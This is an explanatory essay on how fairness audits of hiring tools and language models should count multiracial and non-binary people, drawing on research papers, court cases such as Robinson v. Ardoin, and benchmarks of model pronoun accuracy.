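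Using more detailed groups can make outcomes worse when a system has to satisfy a fairness requirement for each one. *Individual and group fairness in geographical partitioning* (2025) divided the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles into districts under two schemas. One had seven racial groups, including the 13.4% of residents who were multiracial, and the other had only Black, Asian and everyone else. Requiring fair representation for all seven groups left everyone worse off, including the disadvantaged groups it was meant to help. This result bears on how many fairness requirements to put on a design, but not on how many groups an audit should report, because reporting another group doesn't add a requirement.

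### Why overlapping groups break some methods

Counting a multiracial person in every group that applies is easy in a table of selection rates. It is harder in methods for correcting unfairness, because many of them require each person to belong to exactly one group.

Some methods leave a trained model unchanged and adjust its decisions by using a different cut-off score for each group. Suppose a hospital offers extra care to White patients who score at least 60 and Black patients who score at least 55. A patient who is both Black and White and scores 57 qualifies under one cut-off but not the other. Reweighting has a similar problem. It gives some training examples more weight than others, depending on each person's group and outcome, so a person in two groups would have two different weights. Statistical tests that compare two groups also usually assume that nobody is in both.

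One solution is to treat each box on the form as a separate yes-or-no attribute. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) distinguishes three ways to build groups from several attributes. Applied to the boxes for Black and White, they work like this:

| Type of group | Groups for the two boxes | Can a person be in several? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intersectional | Black only, White only, both, neither | No |
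| Independent | Everyone who ticked Black, everyone who ticked White, and those who didn't tick each box | Yes |
| Gerrymandering intersectional | All of the above | Yes |

Intersectional groups don't overlap, as older methods require, and using them amounts to applying the stand-alone rule. But the number of groups grows quickly with the number of boxes, and many groups will contain very few people.

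Independent groups are larger, but they can hide a low selection rate for multiracial applicants. Suppose the tool selects 57 of the 100 applicants who ticked only Black, 250 of the 500 who ticked only White and 15 of the 50 multiracial applicants, who ticked both. The selection rate is 48.0% among everyone who ticked Black and 48.2% among everyone who ticked White. The impact ratio rounds to 1.00, yet the tool selects multiracial applicants only about half as often as those who ticked only Black. The high rate for applicants who ticked only Black offsets the low rate for multiracial applicants.

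An auditor can avoid this by checking single boxes and combinations together. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) does so for online comments that mention one or more religions. It forms a subgroup for every possible combination, so a comment about Christianity and Judaism belongs to "Christian", "Jewish" and "Christian and Jewish". It then takes the largest difference in false positive rates (the share of acceptable comments wrongly flagged) between any two subgroups.

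The same approach would work for selection rates. In the first case from the worked example, the rates are 38.0% for everyone who ticked Black, 48.2% for everyone who ticked White, and 30.0% for everyone who ticked both. The largest difference is 18.2 percentage points, between the last two. Two boxes produce only three subgroups to check, but the seven categories of the 2024 federal standard produce 127.

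Estimates for rare combinations are unreliable, so the study gives small subgroups less weight in its main results. It also omits comments that mention no religion. The same rule applied to a race form would exclude people who left the question blank.

### Multicalibration and subgroup fairness

Someone still has to decide which groups to check. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) argues that no single way of dividing people into groups is correct, since South Asians, for example, could reasonably be their own group or part of a larger Asian group. So it looks for definitions of fairness that an algorithm can satisfy for any collection of groups, without knowing what the groups are.

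A hiring tool that selects some applicants and rejects others can't have equal selection rates across every possible group, because one possible group is everyone it rejected, whose selection rate is zero. Multicalibration and subgroup fairness, two methods from theoretical computer science, instead use a long but limited list of groups, which may overlap.

Multicalibration, introduced by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, concerns the accuracy of scores. A score is calibrated if it matches what happens on average. If a tool gives some applicants a 60% chance of doing well in a job, about 60% of them should do well. Multicalibration requires this within every group on the list, up to a small tolerance α:

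|share of people in group g with score v who do well − v| ≤ α

The basic algorithm works by repeated correction:

1. It checks each group at each score level.
2. If it finds a group whose scores are too high or too low by more than the tolerance, it adjusts those people's scores.
3. It checks all the groups again, because the adjustment may have affected people who also belong to other groups.
4. It stops when no group is outside the tolerance.

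The process eventually stops because each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. A Black-and-White applicant counts in the checks for Black, White, and Black-and-White applicants, but gets only one score.

Accurate scores don't guarantee equal selection rates. If multiracial applicants have had less access to training that the job requires, a multicalibrated tool may correctly give them lower scores and select so few of them that it fails the four-fifths rule.

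Subgroup fairness, the answer of Kearns and colleagues to fairness gerrymandering, can be applied to selection rates directly. It compares each group's rate with the rate for all applicants and multiplies the gap by the group's share of the population:

violation = group's share of all applicants × |overall selection rate − group's selection rate|

In the first case, the tool selected 307 of 650 applicants, or 47.2%, which gives these figures:

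| Group | Share of applicants | Selection rate | Gap from overall rate | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ticked Black | 23.1% | 38.0% | 9.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Ticked White | 84.6% | 48.2% | 1.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Ticked both | 7.7% | 30.0% | 17.2 points | 1.3 points |

The people who ticked both boxes have by far the largest gap, but their violation is smaller than that of everyone who ticked Black, because the method weights each gap by group size and fewer people ticked both. Wang and colleagues criticise this weighting. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, the method would flag the group of everyone who ticked Black but not the group who ticked both.

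Without the weighting, a handful of people with unusual results could dominate the audit. An auditor who uses it can still publish the unweighted gap of 17.2 points beside the weighted figure.

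## Should multiracial people be merged with another group or stand alone?

The rule for counting multiracial people can decide whether a tool passes an audit. No calculation can establish which rule is right, because that depends partly on how discrimination works. People may treat a multiracial applicant as a member of a minority, as someone of mixed race, or as each at different times. Researchers and lawyers have defended four policies: merge multiracial people into a minority group, report them separately, count them in every group they belong to, or choose a method to fit the suspected cause of the disparity.

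### Merging multiracial people into a minority group

The case for merging is based on how others treat multiracial people. In *On The Edge*, Campbell and Emmanuel (2019) observe that people typically describe and treat someone with a Black parent as solely African American. An interviewer who is prejudiced against Black people is unlikely to make an exception for an applicant who also ticked "White". If the auditor leaves that applicant out of the Black figures, the audit loses some of the evidence of anti-Black discrimination.

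Merging also keeps a minority group's count higher, which civil-rights organisations wanted in the census dispute of the 1990s. This matters most for the smallest groups. Most American Indian and Alaska Native people also report another race or ethnicity, so an auditor who moved everyone who does so to a multiracial row might have too few people left in the original group to calculate a reliable rate.

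Critics object that merging revives the one-drop rule by giving people a single race that they may not accept. Defenders of merging can reply that an audit measures how others treat people, and that people remain free to identify as they like. That is a good answer for a Black-and-White applicant whom others see as Black, but it is weaker for one whom others see as White, and it doesn't settle where to put someone who is Black and Asian. Merging also hides any difference in how multiracial and monoracial members of the group are treated.

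### Reporting multiracial people separately

Some prejudice may target people because they are mixed-race. The law professor Nancy Leong argues in *Judicial Erasure of Mixed-Race Discrimination* that this hostility is distinct. A bigot might see a mixed-race person as polluted or confused, or as an opportunist who claims a minority identity to gain an advantage, which are suspicions that someone of one race would not attract.

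In *Asking MultiCrit Questions* (2024), Lam-Hine, Forthal and colleagues describe a related problem, "monoracism", which is racism that privileges single-race identities and erases multiracial people's experiences. The four researchers, all multiracial epidemiologists, point out that multiracial Americans have some of the highest rates of asthma, obesity and mental illness of any racial group, but that few studies try to explain why. Of 958 grants from the US National Institutes of Health with a racial or ethnic group in the title, only two mentioned multiracial, biracial or mixed-race people.

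These health figures are a good reason to report multiracial people separately, since nobody would know about the disparities if every survey had merged multiracial people into other groups. The figures are weaker evidence of monoracism, because poverty or discrimination against one of a person's races could also cause poor health.

Giving multiracial people a separate row takes them out of the figures for other minority groups. A report can address this by also publishing a figure for everyone who ticked "Black", which keeps multiracial Black people in the Black count. A single multiracial row also combines mixtures that may have little in common. Each common mixture can have its own row instead, but these rows may be too small to be reliable.

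### Counting people in several groups

A Black-and-White applicant might meet one interviewer who dislikes Black people and another who distrusts people of mixed race. *Examining Racial Identity Invalidation, Curvy Ideal Internalization, and Maladaptive Orthorexia Symptoms*, a study of Black-and-White women, describes multiracial people as facing both anti-Black and multiracial discrimination. Multiracial discrimination includes "identity invalidation", when others refuse to accept that a person is multiracial. If people have more than one racial identity and face more than one kind of discrimination, counting them in only one group, whether Black or multiracial, leaves out part of how they were treated.

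The weakness of counting multiracial people in every racial group they tick is that it gives those groups equal weight, although other people may not. Suppose employers see a Black-and-White applicant as Black and reject them for it. Counting the applicant in both groups includes that rejection in the White figures, which narrows the measured gap between Black and White applicants. Adding a multiracial row can reveal problems that affect only multiracial people, but the applicant still counts in the White figures.

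### Choosing a method to fit the suspected cause

Sarah Forthal argues in *A Mechanism-Driven Approach to Categorizing Multiracial Participants in Biomedical Research* (2025) that no single method is best. The paper is an appendix to a report on race in biomedical research from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. A National Academies committee commissioned the paper but did not necessarily adopt its views.

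Forthal wants researchers to begin by naming the mechanism that they think links race to the outcome. They should then ask which aspect of a multiracial person's identity matters most for that mechanism, and place the person in the group whose risk they are most likely to share. She gives these examples, which she describes only as a starting point:

| Suspected cause of a health disparity | Suggested treatment of multiracial people |
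| --- | --- |
| Racial discrimination | Count in every group that applies |
| Lack of belonging or acceptance of one's identity | One multiracial group |
| Unmet need for psychiatric treatment | Merge into the most advantaged group |
| Chronic illness | Count in every group that applies, plus a multiracial group |
| Childhood adversity, trauma or poverty | Merge into the most disadvantaged group |

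The first row is the most relevant to a hiring audit. Forthal recommends leaving out a multiracial group in that case because most existing measures of discrimination don't cover experiences specific to multiracial people, such as having their identity questioned. If a measure does cover them, she suggests adding a multiracial group or separating the mixtures.

The choice can also affect findings about other groups. Forthal cites a study of men living with HIV in which finding a difference in stigma between Black and White men depended on how the researchers classified multiracial participants.

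Her approach makes sense when the cause of a disparity is reasonably clear. Suppose a résumé-screening tool marks down graduates of historically Black colleges. A Black-and-White graduate loses as many points as a Black one, so an auditor has good reason to count both as Black. If recruiters instead reject people whose appearance they find racially ambiguous, the auditor needs a separate row for multiracial people. But an auditor often has only a table of results at first and doesn't know why the groups differ.

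Merging can also make the reasoning circular. Forthal suggests merging multiracial people with the most advantaged group in studies of unmet psychiatric need because multiracial people get treatment at rates similar to those of White Americans. A researcher who merges them for that reason can no longer use the merged figures to check whether the rates are still similar.

Researchers may pick a cause to justify the result they want. Forthal's requirement that they name the cause gives some protection, and they could strengthen it by fixing the method before they see any results. When the cause is unknown, an auditor can run several methods and publish all the results, so that readers can see whether the tool passes under one method and fails under another.

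### How multiracial plaintiffs fare in court

Court records might show whether multiracial people face a distinct kind of discrimination, but legal scholars interpret them differently. Leong's survey of the case law concludes that courts tend to recast claims of multiracial discrimination as claims by members of one race. In her view, this prevents plaintiffs from proving what happened to them. Eisenstadt found the same pattern in cases from Virginia, Texas and Minnesota. The courts noted that plaintiffs called themselves biracial or multiracial, then described them only as Black for the rest of the opinion, even when the alleged insults seemed aimed at their mixed race.

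In the abstract of *Judges and the Judging of Mixed-Race Racial Identity Discrimination Claims* (2018), Tanya Hernández, a law professor at Fordham University, disputes the belief that judges used to Black/White racism cannot understand discrimination against multiracial people. In a talk covered by University Times' *Law is still black & white, not multiracial, Fordham prof says*, she argued that when multiracial plaintiffs lose, it is "not because they are multiracial". One of her examples is a Black-and-White physical education teacher in Boca Raton, Florida, who said that his school district had reassigned him out of prejudice. She says he lost because he had too little evidence of any kind of prejudice.

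Leong and Hernández could both be right about the cases. A judge may describe a biracial plaintiff as Black and still reject the claim for an ordinary lack of evidence. They disagree more about whether the law needs to change. Hernández sees no need for new multiracial laws, whereas Leong thinks the existing categories distort what plaintiffs can say. Neither reading settles how to count people in an audit, because a judge's wording is poor evidence of how an employer saw the plaintiff.

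A newer review, *A Missing Race* (Grilo, 2026), published in PLOS ONE in November, gives perceived race a larger role. It examined federal and state anti-discrimination laws, official guidance on the federal laws, and court documents. Among the federal laws it reviewed, only those on hate crimes mentioned "perceived" or "multiracial" in their text or guidance. Most states likewise protected perceived race only in their hate-crime laws.

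Grilo sorted the court cases into three groups, "identity congruent", "partial identity congruent" and "identity incongruent", based on how well the race the discriminator had in mind matched the plaintiff's own identity. Identity-incongruent cases were the least likely to succeed.

Scientific American's *What Racial Discrimination Will Look Like in 2060* discusses *Burrage v. FedEx Freight*, in which the plaintiff said that colleagues had harassed him because they mistakenly thought he was Mexican. In 2012, a federal court in Ohio held that Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination, did not cover discrimination based on perceived characteristics, because Congress had not explicitly included them.

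Grilo's finding fits this legal obstacle well, but it doesn't measure how common such discrimination is. Most people who experience discrimination never sue, and the cases that reach court differ in the strength of their evidence, which Hernández thinks decides their outcome.

The finding also doesn't show that audits need a multiracial row. Grilo proposes protecting perceived race explicitly. Suppose a recruiter who is biased against Latinos rejects a Black-and-White applicant whom he takes for Latino. The form still lists the applicant as Black and White, and no way of counting those two boxes would put the rejection in the Latino figures, where it belongs. To count it there, the auditor would need to know how the recruiter saw the applicant.

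### Do language models treat "mixed race" users differently?

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested whether giving language models information about the user changes their answers to political questions. The researchers put a short biography, such as "I am a Black man in my 40s", before each survey question and varied the user's race, gender, age, education and political ideology. "Mixed Race" was its own category, as were Indigenous, Jewish and South Asian.

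Researchers measured the models' answers on a five-point political scale. Compared with an otherwise similar White user, a mixed-race user shifted the answers of the six open-weight (downloadable) models by 0.04 to 0.10 points, in the same direction as a user who said they were liberal. The shift was -0.06 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Luna. The effects of race were generally small, and several were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for similarities between related answers. By comparison, the gap between liberal and conservative users was 0.61 to 1.48 points.

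So the models did not single out mixed-race users much. This is weak evidence against giving multiracial people their own group in a hiring audit, because a shift in political stance is not a harm and the models were given only a label, with no face, surname or work history. The single "Mixed Race" label also can't show whether a model would respond differently to someone who is Black and White than to someone who is Asian and White.

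Other studies use terms like "multi-race" for something other than multiracial identity. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared the races of fictional workers that language models invented for 41 occupations with US labour statistics. To estimate the real share of "multi-race" workers in an occupation, it added the percentages who were White, Black, Asian and Hispanic and counted any excess over 100% as "multi-race". If an occupation were 78% White, 12% Black, 7% Asian and 18% Hispanic, the total would be 115% and the "multi-race" share 15%.

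Most of that 15% would be Hispanic workers who also reported a race. An appendix acknowledges this and explains that the labour statistics don't separately report combinations such as Black and White. The shortage of "multi-race" workers among those the models invented is therefore mainly a shortage of Hispanic workers who also have a stated race.

### Differences among multiracial people

A stand-alone group can hide large differences between people of different racial mixtures, and any argument for one has to address this. The education scholar Gary Orfield, quoted by UCLA, says that multiracial people with Black ancestry face challenges that other multiracial people do not, and warns against losing sight of anti-Black discrimination in particular. He was commenting on the UCLA Civil Rights Project's *Discrimination in the 21st Century*, in which Gregory Leslie and Natalie Masuoka advise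 against a single policy for all mixed-race people because it could do more harm than good. They also want more consensus on how to count mixed-race people, and more money for measuring the discrimination they face.

Appearance matters as well as ancestry. Lam-Hine and colleagues cite research in which light-skinned multiracial people had better health than dark-skinned ones. Two siblings who tick the same race boxes could therefore have quite different experiences, and even a table row for their exact mixture would average their results together.

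Lam-Hine and colleagues report that the largest group of multiracial Americans is American Indian or Alaska Native and White, although many people assume that most are Black and White or Asian and White. The Census Bureau's recoding of answers such as "Cherokee" may have added to this group in 2020. Its members are the least likely to describe themselves as multiracial, so a "multiracial" row built from ticked boxes can contain many people who would not call themselves that.

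One compromise, which Forthal found in earlier research, is to divide multiracial people into those who are partly White and those who are not. Each group would include more people than a separate row for each mixture. But Black-and-White and Asian-and-White applicants would still share a row, so this would not address the difference that worries Orfield. Where there are enough people, separate rows for the most common mixtures are better.

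### Louisiana's dispute over who counts as Black

Some civil-rights advocates are wary of mixed categories because of their history. Lam-Hine and colleagues contrast the American one-drop rule, which legally classified mixed people with Black ancestry as Black, with "blood quantum" laws, which tied Native status to a person's share of Native ancestry. Blood quantum laws limited Indigenous sovereignty, and under them mixed ancestry could weaken a person's claim to be Indigenous.

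In a recent dispute over how to count Black voters, Louisiana's lawyers asked the courts to use a narrower definition of "Black" when judging whether the state's congressional map was fair. In a summary of their research, Abdu and colleagues describe the state as trying to disenfranchise Black voters by "reclassifying multiracial Black residents as non-Black". This is an overstatement, because Louisiana didn't change anyone's official race.

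The definition of "Black" mattered under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits voting rules that give racial minorities less opportunity to elect their preferred candidates. Black voters who wanted a second majority-Black district had to show that Black residents could make up more than half of its voting-age population. They counted everyone who had ticked "Black" on the census, whatever else they had ticked. The state wanted to count only non-Hispanic people who had ticked "Black" alone or both "Black" and "White".

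The two definitions therefore differed on people who were Black and Hispanic, or Black and another minority race. Michigan Public's *Who counts as Black in voting maps?* (2022) explains that both definitions counted Black-and-White residents who were not Hispanic as Black.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Robinson v. Ardoin* (2022) gives both counts for one of the maps that the voters' experts proposed:

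| Proposed district | Everyone who ticked "Black" | The state's narrower count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| District 2 | 51.55% | 50.02% |
| District 5 | 51.79% | 50.96% |

In District 2, the narrower count excluded 9,184 people of voting age and left a Black majority of only about 100 people. Both districts had a Black majority under either definition. Another expert found two majority-Black districts in each of four maps even when counting only non-Hispanic citizens who ticked "Black" and nothing else. The choice of definition would not have changed the outcome here, but it could have with slightly different boundaries.

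Judge Shelly Dick chose the broad count. She relied mainly on *Georgia v. Ashcroft*, a 2003 case in which the Supreme Court counted everyone who identified as Black because the case concerned only one minority group. The Court added that a narrower count might be more relevant in a case comparing different minorities. This is close to Forthal's position that the right count depends on the question.

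Dick also pointed to Louisiana's past. For decades, its courts had treated anyone with a "traceable amount" of Black ancestry as Black. A 1970 law replaced this test with a threshold of more than one thirty-second Black ancestry, which applied until 1983. The historian Wendy Gaudin told NPR that such "blood math" served to preserve White wealth and political power. Dick thought it would be paradoxical for the state to adopt a narrow definition now that a broad one helped Black voters. In *Robinson v. Ardoin* (2022), a Fifth Circuit panel refused to suspend her ruling and found the state unlikely to win on this point.

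Black voters have since lost ground for other reasons. Louisiana later adopted a map with two majority-Black districts, but the Supreme Court struck it down in April 2026 as an unconstitutional racial gerrymander (OPB, *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an unconstitutional racial gerrymander*, 2026). The decision severely weakened Section 2. A month later, the state's lawmakers approved a map that eliminates one of the two districts (Gringlas, *Louisiana lawmakers pass a congressional map to dismantle a majority-Black district*, 2026).

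The Louisiana case is a good reason to be wary of definitions that remove multiracial people from a minority's count. It is a weaker argument against a separate row for multiracial people in an audit, as long as the auditor also publishes a total for everyone who ticked "Black".

### Finding groups from patterns of segregation

All four approaches use the racial categories on the form. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, question whether fairness work should start from those categories. They argue that a system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality without anyone measuring it, but one that uses racial categories reinforces a classification that societies created to rank people.

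Their alternative is to look for segregation directly. They sketch how this could work:

1. Software examines where people live or whom they know, without seeing anyone's race. It uses unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in data that nobody has labelled.
2. It identifies the lines along which people are separated, which may follow appearance, class or ancestry.
3. It groups people according to those patterns.
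4. The developer applies a fairness test or correction to these groups instead of to official races.

Grouping multiracial people by where they live would remove the need for a counting rule. Two Black-and-White people might each be grouped with their neighbours, one in a segregated Black neighbourhood and the other in a mostly White suburb. The method uses some of the same information as BISG, which guesses race partly from a person's address, but it doesn't guess anyone's race.

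Hanna and colleagues agree with much of the diagnosis, including the complaint that fairness researchers take racial statistics at face value, but they would not replace race with "race-like" groups for measurement. They argue that race is socially constructed, but that people still use it to sort one another, so replacing it would not address the problem. They also expect people to interpret the new groups as races. Customers of DNA-testing companies often treat genetic ancestry as race, even though genetics researchers warn that it is not.

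They also object that housing segregation may be a poor guide to discrimination in jobs, schools or courts, where race works differently. This seems the most serious problem for a hiring audit. A recruiter who rejects a Black-and-White applicant after seeing her face may know nothing about her neighbourhood, yet an audit that grouped her with her White neighbours would count her rejection in the White selection rate. Someone who lives in an integrated area might not fit clearly into any of the software's groups.

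The proposal is more promising for decisions that depend on location. If a lender offers worse terms in certain neighbourhoods, groups based on segregation could reveal a gap that a comparison by self-identified race would obscure, because people who identify with the same race live in many different places. Although Hanna and colleagues object to replacing race altogether, they praise the method for choosing a measure that suits a particular inequality. An auditor of such a lender could use the method and meet their objection by also reporting results by self-identified race.

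## Should non-binary people be merged with another group or stand alone?

An auditor can count a Black-and-White applicant in both the Black group and the White group because the applicant belongs to both. The same reasoning rarely works for gender. Some non-binary people are both men and women, some are neither, and some have a gender that changes over time. If an auditor counts a person who is neither a man nor a woman as both, each group includes someone who doesn't belong there.

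If most employers see only men and women, and so treat a non-binary applicant as one or the other, that supports grouping people by perceived gender. It doesn't support counting non-binary people as both men and women, because an employer who sees a woman treats the applicant only as a woman. Counting in both groups makes more sense for people who say they are both, and an auditor can identify them if the form lets people tick more than one gender.

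### Five ways to group non-binary people

Suppose a tool screens 500 men, 480 women and 20 non-binary applicants, and selects 250, 216 and 6 of them. Among the men and women are 30 transgender people, of whom the tool selects 15. Another 40 applicants left the gender question blank, and the tool selects 19 of those. The selection rate for men is 50%, and the other groups compare with it like this:

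| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio to men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 216 of 480 | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| Non-binary people | 6 of 20 | 30.0% | 0.60 |
| Transgender and non-binary people | 21 of 50 | 42.0% | 0.84 |
| Women and non-binary people | 222 of 500 | 44.4% | 0.89 |
| "Other" (non-binary or blank) | 25 of 60 | 41.7% | 0.83 |

Only a stand-alone group shows the low selection rate for non-binary applicants, and it gives nobody a label that contradicts their own answer. Its main weakness is that it is so small that one more selection would raise the rate by five percentage points. It also combines people with quite different genders, which Dong and Wang criticise as homogenising them.

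Merging non-binary and transgender people makes the group larger, and both may face hostility for departing from gender norms. But most trans women are simply women, and a schema that moves them out of the women's row implies otherwise. An auditor can avoid this by asking about transgender status separately and counting a trans woman in both the women's row and the transgender row. The combined figure can still hide poor treatment of non-binary people if the tool treats transgender men and women much better.

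Some organisations use a group such as "women and gender minorities". This suits a question about whether men dominate a field. Dong and Wang describe women and non-binary researchers who walk into a computer science conference and feel like the only gender minority in a room full of people they perceive as men. But the group is almost useless for testing how non-binary people fare. Non-binary applicants make up 4% of it in this example, so the ratio would still be 0.86 even if the tool had rejected all 20 of them.

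A catch-all "Other" category groups non-binary people with anyone who skipped the question. This is hard to defend on a new form, but on an old one it may be the only alternative to counting non-binary people as men or women.

The remaining option is to group everyone by perceived gender. This puts most non-binary people with men or women, and it usually requires somebody to guess people's gender. Dong and Wang (2026) carefully defend this grouping for some purposes.

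### Dong and Wang on legitimacy and validity

Dong and Wang begin with the beliefs that guessing people's gender is wrong and that guessed genders can reveal real discrimination. They resolve this apparent conflict by distinguishing a prediction's legitimacy (whether it deserves social authority) from its validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure).

They call a gender prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. They conclude that every gender prediction does so to some degree, for three reasons:

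- **The act of predicting.** A wrong guess misgenders someone. Even a correct guess assumes that outsiders can work out a person's gender. Dong and Wang cite Keyes, who argued that no system can include trans people if it decides their gender without their consent.
- **The norms behind the guess.** Software links features such as names or hair with gender. People can challenge one another's assumptions, but usually only the developer can change the software's.
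- **The labels.** Many schemas leave out every gender except man and woman, or put all the others together.

In their view, an illegitimate prediction can still be permissible if its purpose justifies restricting people and it restricts them no more than that purpose requires.

Validity is a separate matter. Dong and Wang imagine an oppressive state whose software accurately identifies members of a group it wants to mistreat. The software's accuracy gives the state no right to use it. Conversely, a respectful source of data can be the wrong one for a particular question, as their examples from employment show:

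| Source of gender data | Measuring the wage gap | Measuring discrimination by online recruiters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People's own answers | Legitimate and valid | Legitimate but invalid |
| Gender perceived from online photos | Illegitimate and invalid | Illegitimate but valid |

A recruiter who looks at an online photo reacts to the gender they perceive, and may never learn how the person identifies.

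### Two kinds of sexism

The second part of the argument comes from the trans author Julia Serano. She uses "traditional sexism" for discrimination against women and femininity, and "oppositional sexism" for discrimination against people who depart from gender norms, including transphobia and homophobia. A trans woman can face both at once.

Guessing whether people are men or women can work for measuring traditional sexism. Suppose a recruiter who prefers men gets a résumé from a non-binary applicant named Emily, assumes that Emily is a woman, and rejects the application. Software that guesses gender from first names also labels Emily a woman. The label doesn't match Emily's identity, but it does match the recruiter's assumption, so the rejection belongs in the figures for perceived women. Dong and Wang make the same point about street harassment, where a man may catcall a non-binary person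 because he takes them for a woman.

The recruiter might instead have nothing against women but reject both Emily and a non-binary applicant named James for listing they/them pronouns. The software would label Emily a woman and James a man, so both groups' selection rates would fall slightly and the gap between them might not change. More accurate guesses about who looks like a man or a woman wouldn't help, because neither label records the pronouns that led to the rejections.

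Dong and Wang conclude that gender imputation "fundamentally cannot capture" harms to transgender and non-binary people. This is a little too strong, because they also accept that software that recognised signs of underrepresented genders might measure some oppositional sexism. Such software would need more than two labels, and an employer could also use it to screen out gender-nonconforming applicants.

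### Guessing gender from names

One of Dong and Wang's three case studies concerns first names. They agree with earlier critics that nothing makes it legitimate to guess real people's gender this way. The people concerned can't contest the guess, and many name lists record sex assigned at birth. But they think the resulting measurements can be valid if researchers narrow the claim and change the method:

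1. The researchers define what they are guessing as "perceived gender based on name", not gender in general.
2. They ask people like the decision-makers, such as job recruiters, what gender they would assume from each name.
3. They use the probabilities instead of giving each person a label. If 60% of recruiters take "Alex" for a man, Alex counts as 0.6 of a perceived man and 0.4 of a perceived woman.
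4. They draw conclusions only about groups, never about individuals.

The result applies only to the stage at which the recruiter sees a name. A recruiter might assume that a woman named Alex is a man when reading her application, then see her as a woman at the interview.

This method fits human recruiters better than automated tools. A résumé-screening tool may ignore names but lower the scores of résumés that list women's colleges or career breaks. A survey of recruiters' assumptions can't show which of these signals the tool uses, although the audit could still find a gap in the tool's results.

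### The objection that non-binary people pay for someone else's audit

The most serious objection to imputation is that it gives every non-binary applicant a false label so that an auditor can look for discrimination against perceived women. Some non-binary people benefit, because others perceive them as women. But the audit can't detect discrimination against people for being non-binary, and a company that passes has less reason to collect the data needed to detect it.

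Dong and Wang concede much of this. They write that imputation implicitly privileges one form of discrimination over the other, and they would allow it only when it brings benefits that no reasonable alternative could. Imputation therefore isn't justified if an auditor can obtain people's own answers. It also isn't justified for a trivial question, even if the guess is perfectly accurate.

They also warn that declaring all imputation invalid would help companies that want to avoid scrutiny. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated borrowers' race to look for discrimination in car loans, opponents of its enforcement powers attacked the statistics.

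This reply is persuasive when an auditor has only old records and suspects that a tool rejects women. It is much less persuasive for an employer designing next year's application form, who can ask applicants their gender. In either case, the published result should be described as a comparison of perceived men and perceived women, because calling it "gender fairness" would overstate what the audit tested.

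### Pronoun tests of language models

Tests of language models provide some evidence that software treats non-binary people differently from both men and women. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) tested whether models would use a person's declared pronouns. Each test item states someone's pronouns, such as "xe" and "xem", and leaves a gap in a sentence for the model to fill. "Xe" is a neopronoun, a newer pronoun that some people use instead of "he", "she" or "they".

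*Do They Understand Them?* (2025), an updated version of the test, gives the original results for models that saw no worked examples:

| Declared pronouns | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| "He" or "she" | 75.9% |
| "They" | 31.0% |
| Neopronouns | 7.6% |

In *MISGENDERED*, giving the models examples raised their accuracy on neopronouns, but it levelled off at 45.4%. For "they", two examples raised GPT-J's accuracy from 33.4% to 50.9% but lowered LLaMA-7B's from 92.5% to 66.1%. The researchers suggest that the models had seen few neopronouns in training and had memorised links between names and pronouns.

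These models are long out of date. The 2025 *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* covers 22 newer and older ones, and tests 11 sets of pronouns: "he", "she", "they" and eight sets of neopronouns. The index is the average of seven scores, each from 0 to 1:

| Score | What a high score means | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pronoun recognition | The model keeps to the given pronouns about equally well for every set | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
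| Sentiment | Changing the pronoun barely changes the tone | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Toxicity | Changing the pronoun barely changes how toxic the text is | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual fairness | Changing the pronoun rarely changes the meaning much | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Stereotypes | Hobbies, traits and colours don't determine the pronoun | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Occupations | Jobs don't determine the pronoun | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
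| Mathematics | The model solves problems equally well with every pronoun | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| **Overall index** | | **0.73** | **0.67** | **0.55** |

GPT-4o had the highest overall score and Vicuna, an older open model, the lowest, at 0.49.

The scores for pronoun recognition and mathematics use the same formula:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + standard deviation of accuracy ÷ mean accuracy)

Suppose a model uses "he" and "she" correctly 90% of the time each, but "xe" only 30% of the time. The mean is 70%, the standard deviation is about 28 percentage points, and the score is 0.71. A model that used each pronoun correctly only 10% of the time would get a perfect score of 1.00, because its accuracy would be the same for all three.

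The scores for stereotypes and occupations measure how close a model comes to using every set of pronouns except "they" equally often. A model with a perfect score would call an unknown plumber "thon", a rare neopronoun, as often as "he". GPT-2, a far weaker model, beats GPT-4o on both scores, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model handles gender well.

The accuracy figures are more informative than the index. The strongest models usually handled "he" and "she" correctly more than 90% of the time, and the best of them did as well with "they". But even the strongest models rarely exceeded 50% on neopronouns such as "ae", "co" and "thon". When the prompt gave no gender, no model chose a neopronoun, and "they" rarely made up more than a tenth of the answers about occupations.

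Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes replaced a pronoun that didn't seem to match a name. Given a writer called Sophia and the pronoun "his", it continued with "her". It could make the same unwanted correction for a non-binary person named Sophia who uses "he".

Pronouns are also an imperfect stand-in for gender. Many non-binary people use "they", "he" or "she", so a model's failures with "thon" affect only some of them.

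### Newer results, and what they leave out

For *ProText* (March 2026), Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues had 100 English speakers write 640 short texts about a person, then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each as journalism and as humour. When a text used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she", following stereotypes such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. Gemini also rewrote a text about a Mr. Jackson, whom the writer called "they", as if it were about a family, "the Jacksons".

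The texts don't say that anyone is non-binary, and people also use "they" when they don't know someone's gender, so not every change was a mistake about a particular person's identity. But a non-binary person who asked one of these models to polish a reference letter could easily get back a letter with the wrong pronoun.

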